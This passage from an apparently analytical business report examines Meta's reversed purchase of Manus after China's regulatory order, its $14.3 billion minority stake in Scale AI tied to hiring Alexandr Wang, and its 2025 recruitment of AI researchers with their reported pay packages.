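It also matters whether the founders planned the move and the sale together. The two were only about half a year apart, which looks suspicious, but Manus was not looking for a buyer when Meta approached it. The founders also had an obvious reason to move that had nothing to do with Meta, because the US Treasury was reviewing their largest American investor. The evidence for a single plan is therefore rather weak. The CTILS argument doesn't strictly need a plan, since it relies on the overall effect, but without one it is hard to see what its limits are. Engineers keep their expertise when they emigrate, so if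 expertise gained in China is enough, a company could remain subject to Chinese review for as long as its founders work for it.

### Was it really about security?

The NDRC never explained what danger the sale posed, so the public case for the order comes mostly from state media. *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition* (Peng, Shen and Sun, 2026), an article in a state-run magazine, said the deal had compliance problems under the security review rules. This complaint is about procedure, and it is reasonable if Beijing has the jurisdiction it claims, because the rules require a review before the buyer completes a purchase.

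The state broadcaster CCTV used a social media account it runs to deny that the order restricted foreign investment and to accuse "certain countries" of using security reviews against other nations' AI, Wong reported in the South China Morning Post. CCTV has a point about reciprocity, since the United States can also review a foreign purchase that nobody reported to it, and the president can order the buyer to sell.

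Morgan Lewis suggested more practical motives. China had paid for research, universities and training, and officials did not want companies to take the results abroad for foreigners' exclusive use. They were also concerned that other founders could copy each of Manus's steps if the purchase was allowed to stand.

These motives are convincing as industrial policy but weaker as a national security argument, because it is hard to find anything in Manus that a hostile country could not already get. The agent ran on American models, and Ji had published most of its engineering lessons. But Chinese state media had celebrated Manus as the next DeepSeek, so losing it to Meta would have been embarrassing as well as damaging.

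Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" and said it expected an appropriate resolution, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Whether the deal complied depends on which countries' laws applied. If Chinese law did, Meta could have obeyed every American and Singaporean rule and still have needed permission from Beijing.

Outside lawyers have mostly avoided saying whether the order was lawful. O'Melveny and Morgan Lewis both say the rules are so broad that regulators had great freedom to act, and they advise clients to plan for that. Both firms sell advice on deals like this one, so they have some reason to stress the risk. Zhou (2026), writing in Beijing, says in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

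The legal argument may not have mattered much. China cannot seize a company in California, but Morgan Lewis expects such an order to be more effective the more the parties still have in China, such as sales, suppliers, staff or family. Meta's apps are blocked there, but Chinese businesses buy ads on them to reach customers abroad. Manus's founders had personal ties to China, and some of the company's executives were not allowed to leave the country. Manus would not have been worth a long fight for a company of Meta's size.

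### Taking Manus out of Meta

By late April, Meta and Manus had shared staff, computer systems and data for four months. They had to separate all of these as well as the ownership.

Meta and Manus began unwinding the deal at the start of June by cutting off access to each other's computer systems. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, described a memo in which Meta's staff were told to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems and not to start new ones. The memo used the term "sunsetting" for this, but it applied only to Manus's use inside Meta, and Manus continued to serve the public.

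The know-how Meta had gained was harder to return. Its engineers had worked with the Manus team for months, and Tom's Hardware (2026) observed that no firewall could make them forget what they had learned. As of June, Meta had not said how it would show the NDRC that it had removed Manus's technology from its products. That would be hard to prove or disprove, especially since so much of the Manus design was public. Meta released its own agent, Muse, in the same month that Manus became independent.

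The separation affected customers in August. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus announced on the 11th that it would delete the data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta bought the company. Those users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to back up their data. They would then lose access to their accounts for two days, and could restore it from 25 August. Manus didn't charge them during the backup period and offered them a bonus for coming back. It sent repeated reminders, but could reach people who had signed up with Facebook or an Apple ID only inside the app because it had no email address for them.

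It seems odd to delete data and then invite people to upload it again two days later. Manus said only that it had to comply with regulations "in specific parts of the world", and *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) noted that it did not specify which ones. Privacy or security rules may have made it difficult for Meta to hand users' data to a company with new owners, a difficulty avoided if users transferred the data themselves. That would also explain why only some users were affected. Manus gave the deadlines in American and European time as well as Singapore time, which fits this explanation, but it might have done so anyway because it has many customers in America and Europe.

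Meta and Manus finished separating on 1 September, 127 days after the NDRC's order, and Manus now called itself an "independent agent lab". Meta had owned Manus for 119 days when the NDRC issued the order.

### Who paid whom?

Meta had already paid at least three of Manus's owners, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, by June, according to Tom's Hardware, so somebody had to buy the company back to reverse the sale.

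In June the founders were discussing raising about $1 billion from outside investors for a buyback that valued Manus at $2 billion or more. A month later there was a different plan. *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) recounted a Financial Times report that a group of earlier investors, including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, would buy Manus back at a $2 billion valuation. Tencent would have the largest stake but still a minority, so no single investor would control the company. Some of the former owners were not expected to take part. Those who did would more or less be returning the money from the sale and getting their shares back.

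Manus's ownership was still unsettled in early September, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). The final terms, including how much Meta got back and from whom, remain undisclosed.

The second-quarter results that Meta (2026) published in July show that its goodwill fell from $24.7 billion at the end of March to $23.4 billion at the end of June. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify separately. Manus had few physical assets, so goodwill was probably a large part of its price, and removing Manus from the accounts would produce a fall of about this kind. Meta gave no reason for the fall, and the results do not mention Manus, a refund or a loss on the deal.

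If so, Meta had probably not written the money off. A write-off lowers profit without using cash, so a company adds it back when it works out its cash flow. The line where Meta would most naturally have added it back was minus $56 million for the quarter, so it is unlikely to include a loss of more than a billion dollars. More likely, Meta had reclassified Manus as an asset it was about to sell. It records such assets under "prepaid expenses and other current assets", which grew by $2.3 billion in the quarter, although that line also includes data-centre assets and many other items. Meta attributed a $2.4 billion charge that quarter to legal proceedings and never connected it with Manus, although the amount is close to the price of Manus.

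Meta does not seem to have received a refund of that size by the end of June either. Its cash flow statement shows $101 million spent on acquisitions in the quarter and almost nothing received under other investing activities. This is consistent with press reports that the buyback was still under discussion in July.

In its report for the first quarter, Meta listed $2.17 billion that it still owed for businesses and intangible assets, up from $159 million a year earlier. It did not link the debt to any particular company. If part of the debt was for Manus, Meta could have cancelled some payments instead of trying to get the money back.

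If Meta paid the $2.5 billion that the Wall Street Journal reported, and the investors bought Manus back for $2 billion, Meta lost about $500 million, or two and a half days of operating profit at its second-quarter rate. If the original price was only slightly over $2 billion, it lost very little. The loss also depends on how much of the retention pool Meta had already paid to staff. These estimates exclude legal fees and the time Meta's engineers spent connecting Manus to its systems and then disconnecting it.

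### Manus after Meta

In October 2026, after China had rejected Meta's purchase, Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part. Benchmark was not among the investors named. Manus did not disclose its valuation, but it had reportedly been seeking $4 billion, about twice the price that most reports gave for Meta's purchase.

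Manus's revenue had grown faster than that, reportedly reaching an annual run rate of $400 million to $500 million by June, up from $125 million in mid-December. That is growth of 21% to 26% a month, in line with the rate of more than 20% that Manus had claimed before the sale. Meta owned the company for nearly all of this period and was sending it visitors from Ads Manager, so Meta may have caused some of the growth.

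At $4 billion, the new investors would be paying 8 to 10 times the June run rate. Meta had paid $2.5 billion, which was about 20 times the run rate in December but only 5 or 6 times the June figure. The purchase would therefore have been a bargain if Meta had been able to keep Manus, even though it looked expensive at the time.

Investors would pay a lower multiple than Meta did, even though Manus had just tripled its revenue, partly because Meta was buying the whole company and buyers normally pay extra for control. Competition had also become tougher. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had become hugely popular early in the year, and OpenAI had hired its creator to lead its own work on personal agents. After the NDRC's order, investors can also hardly count on selling Manus to an American technology company, which would otherwise be the most obvious way to get their money out.

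A little over a year after laying off most of its staff in China, Manus now plans to hire both there and abroad. It has released Cue, an app that gives an agent its own phone number and a digital wallet. The agent cannot spend more than the budget the user sets. For example, someone planning a dinner could have the agent call restaurants and pay a deposit of up to $50.

Beijing has good reason to be satisfied with the outcome, because Manus has prominent Chinese shareholders again and some of its new jobs will be in China. But the company is in a more delicate position than before, because its closer ties to China give the American government, and the American companies whose models it was built on, more reason to worry about supplying it.

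### Other startups founded in China

Before April 2026, Chinese founders who wanted American money or an American buyer could follow a fairly well-known set of steps, which were to move senior staff abroad, close the company's Chinese operations and stop serving Chinese customers. American investors often insisted on these steps to stay clear of the US rules. The Manus order showed that they could alarm regulators in Beijing, who might see them as evidence that a company was taking its technology out of China.

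It may also hurt such companies in Washington. A startup that had left China could once argue that it was no longer Chinese, so American investors didn't need to report their stakes in it. Morgan Lewis expects that argument to get harder to make, because China has now shown that it can still give such a company orders. This was a prediction and didn't describe anything the Treasury had done.

Under the Chinese rules, a minority stake can trigger a review even without control of the company, if it gives the investor real influence over staff, finances or technology. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) interprets the order as a warning that hiring a company's team instead of buying the company (an "acqui-hire") will not by itself avoid review either.

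A founder who can't sell to an American company may also find it difficult to list on a foreign stock exchange. Many Chinese companies have done so through a holding company in a place like the Cayman Islands, an arrangement known as a red chip structure. China's securities regulator has been tightening its treatment of these structures, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

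Asking the NDRC first is probably the safest course for a buyer, and both O'Melveny and Morgan Lewis suggest considering it. But a full review can last about seven months, whereas Meta and Manus agreed on their deal in about ten days. A startup that triples its revenue in half a year could be worth a very different amount by the time the regulators answer. Morgan Lewis also suggests licensing the technology or setting up a joint venture, but neither arrangement would have given Meta both the product and the team.

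State media advised AI companies to "go global when ready", without explaining how a company can tell when it is ready. Founders who are sure they want foreign investors may be wise to leave China before they build anything. A founder who writes the first line of code in Singapore has a much better answer to the questions the NDRC seems to have asked about Manus than one who moves there with 40 engineers and a finished product.

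## Scale AI: $14.3 billion for a minority stake and a new head of AI

Meta made its largest AI deal of 2025 in June, six months before it bought Manus. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired the founder, Alexandr Wang. Meta was already a Scale customer and could have kept buying data without owning a stake, so access to data alone does not explain the price.

### What Scale AI did

Wang started Scale in 2016 with Lucy Guo, when he was a 19-year-old student at MIT. Scale hired people to draw boxes around pedestrians in street photos, as O'Brien describes in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025). Self-driving car software learns to recognise pedestrians from these marked photos. Scale's customers included General Motors and Toyota.

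Before Scale, a company that needed labelled images could use a crowdsourcing site like Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which had poor quality control, or run a large in-house team, which according to Sacra only companies like Meta and Google could manage. Scale's pay-as-you-go plan cost 2 cents per image and 6 cents per label, so a photo with ten marked objects cost 62 cents. Scale also had its own AI models label the images first, which made its workers faster. Because customers paid by the label rather than by the hour, Scale kept the gain from the faster work.

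Language models need a different kind of labelling. Suppose a laboratory's chatbot gives poor answers about employment contracts. Scale could have lawyers write good answers to a few thousand such questions, and the laboratory would train the model to imitate them. The lawyers could also compare pairs of the model's own answers and pick the better one, which gives the laboratory a way to train the model towards what experts prefer. In April 2025 Scale released a tool that runs a model through benchmarks, finds its weak points and flags where more training data would help, according to the encyclopedia article *Scale AI*. (Conveniently, Scale also sold the data.)

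By then Scale claimed to serve "every leading large language model", with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among its customers. Rivals could share a supplier because Scale had no competing chatbot, and it saved each of them from recruiting thousands of people for projects that might last a few weeks. But Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* lists unreleased model outputs, safety data, scoring rubrics and roadmaps among the things laboratories had to trust it with. Even an order for data reveals something about a laboratory's model, since one that pays for 5,000 chemistry problems probably has a model that is weak at chemistry.

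### The terms of the deal

Scale announced the deal on 12 June 2025. Meta got a 49% non-voting stake, and the two companies agreed to "substantially expand" their existing business together. Wang left for Meta but stayed on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, took over as interim chief executive. About ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went with Wang, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

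Reported prices range from $14.3 billion to about $15 billion, mostly because reporters wrote at different times and rounded differently. The Information's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* reported $14.8 billion before the deal was final, citing two unnamed people. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported "around $15 billion", also citing unnamed sources. Two sources gave Reuters the $14.3 billion figure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang departs to join Meta* (2025).

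The best figure for the price of Meta's 49% stake is probably $14.35 billion, from Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale. That price implies a valuation of $29.3 billion, which matches the "over $29 billion" that Scale announced.

Scale passed Meta's money on to its existing shareholders and to staff with vested equity, and both groups kept their shares. A company that sells new shares normally keeps the money to spend. TechCrunch confirmed that investors received the money as dividends. Accel, an early backer, was due about $2.5 billion, and Index Ventures, Founders Fund and Greenoaks were also in line for large payments. Wang's cash and shares in the deal were worth more than $5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025). Meta had invested in Scale the year before, so it may also have received a small part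 of the payout.

### How Wang got the job

In April 2025, after Llama 4 was poorly received, Zuckerberg began asking people outside Meta for advice. He messaged Wang on WhatsApp, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. His first point was that a laboratory needs very good people more than many people. Zuckerberg was prepared to rebuild the team from scratch.

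Both men told this story on a podcast in October 2026, and Witman retells it in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). By then Meta had a popular agent and a new model to promote, so the two had good reason to make the hire sound inspired. But their account fits what Meta did in the summer of 2025.

Zuckerberg said he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories. Wang was well placed to do that because he knew many people in the industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was a former roommate who had once jokingly told him to network less. Wang had also spent years selling to nearly all of Meta's rivals, so he presumably knew roughly what they were working on, even if he could not pass on their secrets.

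### The premium

Scale's 2024 funding round valued it at $13.8 billion. At that valuation, a 49% stake would have cost about $6.8 billion. Meta paid $14.3 billion, about $7.5 billion more.

Scale paid Meta's $14.3 billion out to its older shareholders, so Meta ended up with 49% of the business alone. Capital Brief relayed a valuation of $28 billion "including the cash invested", which is about the sum of Meta's $14.3 billion and Scale's 2024 valuation of $13.8 billion. That arithmetic implies the business had not gained any value since 2024. If so, Meta still paid a premium, because its 49% cost more than the whole business was worth.

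However, investors had already begun to value Scale more highly. Early in 2025 the company was in talks about a tender offer, in which existing shareholders sell some of their shares, at a valuation of $25 billion (Fortune, 2025). The premium Meta paid is much smaller when measured against that figure.

| Value of all of Scale | Where the value comes from | 49% of it | Meta's payment above that |
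|---|---|---|---|
| $13.8 billion | 2024 funding round | $6.8 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $25 billion | Tender offer under discussion in early 2025 | $12.3 billion | $2 billion |
| About $29 billion | Meta's own deal | $14.3 billion | None |

If $25 billion was a fair price for Scale, growth explains most of the premium, and only about $2 billion was for anything else. Scale had revenue of $870 million in 2024 and expected more than $2 billion in 2025. But it had missed earlier sales and profit targets, and it lost about $150 million in 2024 before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Non-voting shares in a company about to lose its founder should also cost less than ordinary shares. So Meta probably paid more than $2 billion for things other than the shares.

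Better access to data can explain only a small part of the rest. Google, one of Scale's biggest customers, had planned to spend about $200 million with it in 2025. At that rate, $7.5 billion would pay for more than 37 years of data, and even $2 billion would pay for ten. Meta may have wanted priority over other customers, or work designed around its own models, but it could have bought those for much less.

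That leaves hiring Wang as the reason for the deal. Meta could have offered him a job without buying anything, but his leaving would probably have reduced the value of his large stake in Scale, and it would have angered the other investors. Paying all the shareholders solved both problems. It also made the deal expensive, because most of the money went to people Meta was not hiring.

No published figure shows how much of the $14.3 billion Meta paid for the shares, how much for the data and how much for Wang. The closest is the roughly $500 million that Meta did not record as an investment in Scale. Companies usually have to record money separately if it buys something other than shares, such as the future work of new employees. If Meta did that here, its accountants valued Wang, his colleagues and any other extras at about $500 million. I doubt anybody at Meta thought Wang was worth so little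 to the company, and an accountant would find it hard to value him at all.

### Why stop at 49%?

Large technology companies had already found ways to get a startup's leaders without buying the startup. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the chatbot company Inflection AI, and some of his colleagues, and also acquired technology from the company. Inflection's investors got an immediate return, and a smaller Inflection kept selling to businesses. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and key employees and licensed its AI systems and datasets. Google hired Character.AI's leaders, licensed its technology and paid its investors.

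Meta instead bought a large block of Scale's shares and hired very few of its people. Scale kept about 99% of its staff and all of its business, so it was much better placed to continue than a startup that had lost most of its researchers.

All of these deals were structured in ways that made a competition authority less likely to intervene. In the United States, a buyer normally has to notify the government before completing a large purchase of voting shares, but not of non-voting shares. Authorities can still investigate such deals. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, although it then cleared it.

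*Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (The Decoder, 2025) cites a CNBC report that Meta chose the structure to avoid the regulatory risks of a full acquisition. Meta called the deal a "strategic partnership and investment". CNBC's explanation is plausible because Meta was already fighting an antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, had accused Meta of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to get rid of competitors, and wanted a court to make it sell them. The trial had finished in May 2025, and the judge had not yet ruled.

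Buying all of Scale at that moment would have been risky, because Meta would have controlled a company that supplied Google and OpenAI, and could have refused to serve them or looked at their data. A minority stake also had a commercial advantage. Scale's value depended on selling to Meta's rivals, and they were more likely to stay if Scale could say it was still independent.

Meta won the FTC case on 18 November 2025. Judge James Boasberg found that the FTC had not shown that Meta currently held a monopoly, partly because Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

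Meta bought both Limitless and Manus outright within six weeks of the ruling, but the timing is weak evidence that winning the case freed it to buy whole companies again. Meta had bought smaller startups whole while the case was still undecided. Limitless and Manus were also less risky to buy than Scale, because neither was an important supplier to Meta's rivals. The ruling may have made Meta's lawyers more relaxed in December, but Meta probably could have made both purchases without it.

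### A manager in charge of researchers

The Information thought the price looked generous to Scale's shareholders. A second objection was that Wang was not a researcher and had never led the development of a frontier model, although he had built a company that sold data to people who make them.

Yann LeCun made this criticism most bluntly when he told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Wang had no experience of research. LeCun had just left as Meta's chief AI scientist and had long doubted large language models, so he would probably have objected to most candidates for the job. Still, the objection has some force, because the head of an AI laboratory has to decide which experiments get scarce computing time, and somebody who has never run such experiments must rely on other people's judgement.

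In effect, Meta's position in the summer of 2025 was that Wang would build and run the team, and its members would supply the science. When Meta reported its results in July, Zuckerberg described an "elite, talent-dense team" under Wang (Fortune, 2025). He told investors that he had spent much of the quarter building it himself, and that people wanted to join because Meta could offer them "unparalleled compute" and billions of users (Meta, 2025). The same month, Meta made Shengjia Zhao, a researcher from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new division.

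This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about research, because many good laboratories have a manager at the top and a scientist directing the research. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about price. If Wang was valuable mainly as a recruiter, it is hard to tell how many researchers came because of him, since Zuckerberg was also recruiting in person and offering enormous pay packages.

### Scale without Wang

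The day after the announcement, Scale's employees gathered at headquarters without knowing whether Wang was still their boss. He told them how he had started the company, and cried. He and Droege then shook hands and hugged, and the meeting ended after 30 minutes without any questions from staff.

Customers began to leave almost at once. OpenAI confirmed within days that it was phasing out its work with Scale, according to Fortune (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI had started to reduce its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialised suppliers. Google's withdrawal mattered more, because the $200 million it had planned to spend in 2025 equalled 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue.

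Competing data suppliers welcomed the deal. The head of Mercor, one such supplier, reported a jump in demand from clients leaving Scale, according to Ticong's *$14B Meta Investment in Scale AI Boosts Plans for Superintelligence Lab*. Scale denied that OpenAI's spending had changed.

In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Droege's explanation that "we ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year". That may be true, and would mean that some of the trouble began before Meta invested. But losing several large customers in a month could also have left Scale with too much capacity.

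In November, Dennis Cinelli, then Scale's finance chief, was still trying to dispel the impression that the company was finished. "We’re still an independent company, we’re not captive to Meta," he said, according to Newsio (2025). He said Scale worked with all the major AI labs but declined to discuss specific customers.

Scale did better in 2025 than press coverage of its decline suggested. It told Forbes that its revenue was just short of $1 billion, up about 15% from 2024. According to *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026), 2025 was the company's best year ever, and it signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter. Some of the revenue presumably came from Meta, which had agreed to buy more from Scale. The total was less than half of the $2 billion or more that Scale had expected when Meta agreed on the price of its stake.

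Droege kept Scale growing by moving it away from data labelling and towards building AI applications for large organisations. He told Axios (2026) that AI was often too unreliable for important work, and that Scale's engineers could fix this for a particular customer's tasks. A hospital, for example, might want an AI system that summarises patients' records, and would need someone to test it on real cases and correct the kinds of mistakes it makes. Customers have included Ernst & Young, Cisco, BP, the Mayo Clinic and the US military. None of them competes with Meta to build frontier models, so they have less reason to care who owns Scale.

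By July 2026, Scale expected this business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Francis deSouza, the former Google Cloud executive, replaced Droege as CEO in August.

Scale still supplies data for frontier models, but that business is less secure. In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that does this work, as Faisal reported in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026). Faisal lists OpenAI and Google among the laboratories the team serves, so they may have kept or resumed some of their business with Scale. In 2025 the company claimed to serve every leading language model, but its July 2026 announcement referred to "many of the major frontier labs" (Scale AI, 2026).

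That announcement also calls Wang the chairman of Scale's board. He therefore runs Meta's AI work and chairs the board of a company that wants to handle confidential data for Meta's competitors. A cautious laboratory would probably worry more about this dual role than about Meta's shares in Scale.

### What is the stake worth now?

Meta values its stake in Scale at what it paid, under an accounting rule called the measurement alternative. It changes the value only if similar shares are sold at a visible price or if Meta decides that the stake has lost value. Meta can use this rule because it says it has no significant influence over Scale. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) gives about $29 billion as Scale's latest confirmed valuation. That figure therefore still comes from Meta's own purchase.

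A large write-down of the Scale stake in 2025 seems unlikely. Meta's holdings in private companies grew from $22.0 billion in June to $27.5 billion at the end of the year, according to accounts on edgar.tools, while it spent only about $3.1 billion in cash on new holdings. Gains elsewhere could have offset a loss on Scale, but only if the loss was fairly small or the gains were very large.

An outside investor might value Scale at less than $29 billion, which is about 29 times its 2025 revenue. The new investors in Manus were expected to pay 8 to 10 times revenue in October 2026, and Manus was growing much faster. At ten times revenue, Scale would be worth about $10 billion and Meta's share about $4.9 billion. Wang, his colleagues and the data would have to be worth the other $9.4 billion, which is about six weeks of Meta's operating profit in mid-2025.

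This comparison is crude because Scale and Manus are different businesses and the Manus valuation is only a reported figure. A public listing would give a much better answer, but Vogel, who becomes Scale's finance chief in January 2027, says it is too early for one.

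## Hiring researchers one by one, and the bids that failed

After the Scale AI deal, Meta hired researchers to work under Wang, mostly one at a time. According to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, Zuckerberg went through AI papers, listed the most-cited authors and interviewed candidates himself. HR Dive (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes emails and WhatsApp messages to people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories, soon followed by offers. One researcher thought the message was a hoax and didn't answer for several days.

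Citations are only a rough guide to who can train a frontier model, because the leading laboratories now publish little about how they do it. But Zuckerberg was an outsider to the field, and he could use a list of authors as a starting point.

Many of the people Zuckerberg approached were sceptical of Meta's AI work, didn't know how it would organise its teams, and saw a conflict between his plans and Yann LeCun's views. Meta had to offer them enough money to leave jobs that looked better.

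### The names in the memo

When Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) on 30 June 2025, he named eleven new employees in an internal memo, besides Wang and Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub. In *Zuck's Eleven*, Siegler counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice AI startup.

Zuckerberg also listed what each of them had worked on. Shengjia Zhao had helped create ChatGPT, Jack Rae had led the early training stage of Google's Gemini, and Huiwen Chang had worked on image generation for GPT-4o. Joel Pobar, the recruit from Anthropic, had already spent about a decade at Meta. Jones (2025), in *Meta's new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans*, noted their wide range of skills. That range suggests Meta wanted people for every stage of building a model, rather than a team with one shared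 idea about how to do it.

The list left out three researchers whom Meta had just hired from OpenAI's Zurich office. Meta kept recruiting after June, and by August it had hired more than 50 people for its AI effort.

Friedman took charge of AI products. Daniel Gross, an investor and the chief executive of the startup Safe Superintelligence, joined in July as his counterpart. The two ran a venture capital firm, NFDG, and Meta had reportedly also discussed a deal for it. Both were to report to Wang, so three entrepreneurs were leading the division when Zhao became its chief scientist later that month.

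### How a package reaches $250 million

Very large pay packages consist mostly of shares, with salary making up a small part. The employer may add a signing payment, which the recruit usually has to repay if they leave within a year or so. The shares arrive in instalments, typically over four years, and a recruit who leaves early loses the remaining instalments. Some packages also include bonuses that depend on the recruit's work or the company's share price.

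The best-known offer of the summer went to Matt Deitke, who was 24. He had dropped out of a doctorate at the University of Washington and worked at the Allen Institute for AI, where he helped build Molmo, a chatbot that can work with images. In November 2024 he co-founded Vercept, a startup making AI agents, which had about ten employees and had raised $16.5 million. Meta reportedly offered him $125 million, and he turned it down. Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Meta doubled the offer to about $250 million over four years. The New York Times reported that as much as $100 million might come in the first year.

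Nobody has published the breakdown. The table below uses an invented one to show how such a package could work.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Signing payment | $20 million | None | $20 million |
| Shares | $57 million | $57 million | $228 million |
| Total | $77.5 million | $57.5 million | $250 million |

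With this split, a researcher who left after exactly one year would keep $77.5 million and give up $172.5 million. To raise the first-year total to $100 million, Meta would have to increase the signing payment to about $50 million or deliver more of the shares early. Either change would weaken the researcher's reason to stay for the other three years.

The total also depends on Meta's share price. Companies normally fix the number of shares when they make the grant, so if the price then fell by a third, the $228 million in shares would be worth $152 million. If the price doubled, the package would be worth far more than any newspaper reported.

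Deitke joined Meta, but the company has not confirmed what it pays him. Listed American companies have to publish the pay of their top executives, but not that of researchers. The figures for individual researchers in the summer of 2025 are all reported offers, mostly from unnamed people, and the recruits may have accepted different terms.

The reported package was about 15 times everything Vercept had raised, and Meta did not get Vercept with it.

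### Who offered $100 million?

The most disputed number came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, who said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in annual pay. He added that none of his best people had accepted.

Lucas Beyer, one of the three Zurich researchers, replied publicly that they had not received $100 million for signing and called the story "fake news". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest by implying Meta made such offers to everyone. He said only a few people in senior roles could get that much, and not all of it was a signing bonus.

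Much of the disagreement is about what the $100 million covered. eWeek repeated the claim about signing bonuses, but the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by HR Dive, reported that some offers reached "$100 million in total compensation". Over four years, that would be $25 million a year, whereas on Altman's version the same recruit would get more than $200 million in the first year.

Everyone involved had a motive for what they said. Altman wanted his staff to think of Meta as a place people join for money, and Bosworth had thousands of existing employees who had not received anything close to $100 million. Beyer could speak only for himself and his two colleagues. Altman was probably right about the size of the largest offers but wrong about their form. His remark about his best people held up less well, since Zuckerberg announced seven hires from OpenAI less than two weeks later, including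 a co-creator of ChatGPT.

### The companies Meta could not buy

Meta also tried to get whole teams at once. It approached at least three AI startups in 2025 but failed to buy any of them.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Gross and another colleague. The company had no product, but investors valued it at $32 billion in the spring of 2025. Sutskever refused to sell it to Meta. After Gross left for Meta, Sutskever took over as chief executive and wrote that the company was flattered by the attention but wanted to see its work through. Price doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since Sutskever had set up the company to build superintelligence without pressure to release products, and Meta would have been an odd place to do that.

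Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, ran the second company, Thinking Machines Lab. Zuckerberg discussed buying it, but the talks broke down over price and strategy. The same happened with Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. One person told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to end the talks, and another that Perplexity had walked away. Of the three companies, only Perplexity was known for its product rather than for training frontier models.

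These founders could easily refuse Meta because investors were offering them billions of dollars without asking for control. Selling would have meant giving up their independence for money they could largely get anyway. Scale AI's shareholders, by contrast, could take Meta's cash and keep their shares.

Meta then tried to recruit individuals from the startups directly. It hired Gross from Safe Superintelligence, and in July 2025 Wired reported that it had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, a company of about 50. Some of the offers were reportedly worth $200 million to $500 million over four years, and one was worth more than $1 billion. Nobody had accepted by then. Meta disputed the report, saying it had made only a handful of offers there.

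The Wall Street Journal later identified the recipient of the largest offer as Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had worked at Meta for many years. It put the package at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, if Meta's shares did extremely well. A Meta spokesman called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch turned Meta down in the summer, then joined in October on terms that neither side has published. The $1.5 billion figure, the largest of the episode, is among the least reliable because it is the most optimistic value of an offer he rejected.

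In August 2026 Meta hired Luke Metz, a second prominent researcher formerly at Thinking Machines. Metz had left the startup and returned to OpenAI earlier that year before moving to MSL, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Fried describes him as the latest of several leading researchers to move between multiple rival laboratories. Researchers who can do that have a lot of bargaining power, and their employers have little reason to assume they will stay.

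### Four groups and a smaller staff

The new recruits joined a division that already had thousands of people in it. In August 2025 Meta reorganised MSL into four groups:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, develops the large language models. Many of the famous recruits went there.
- FAIR, Meta's older laboratory, continues longer-term research.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, puts the models into things people use.
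- MSL Infra builds and runs the computing systems for the other three.

Meta also froze hiring for the division that month. It described the freeze as ordinary planning after a burst of recruitment, which is believable because Meta had just made more than 50 expensive hires in a couple of months.

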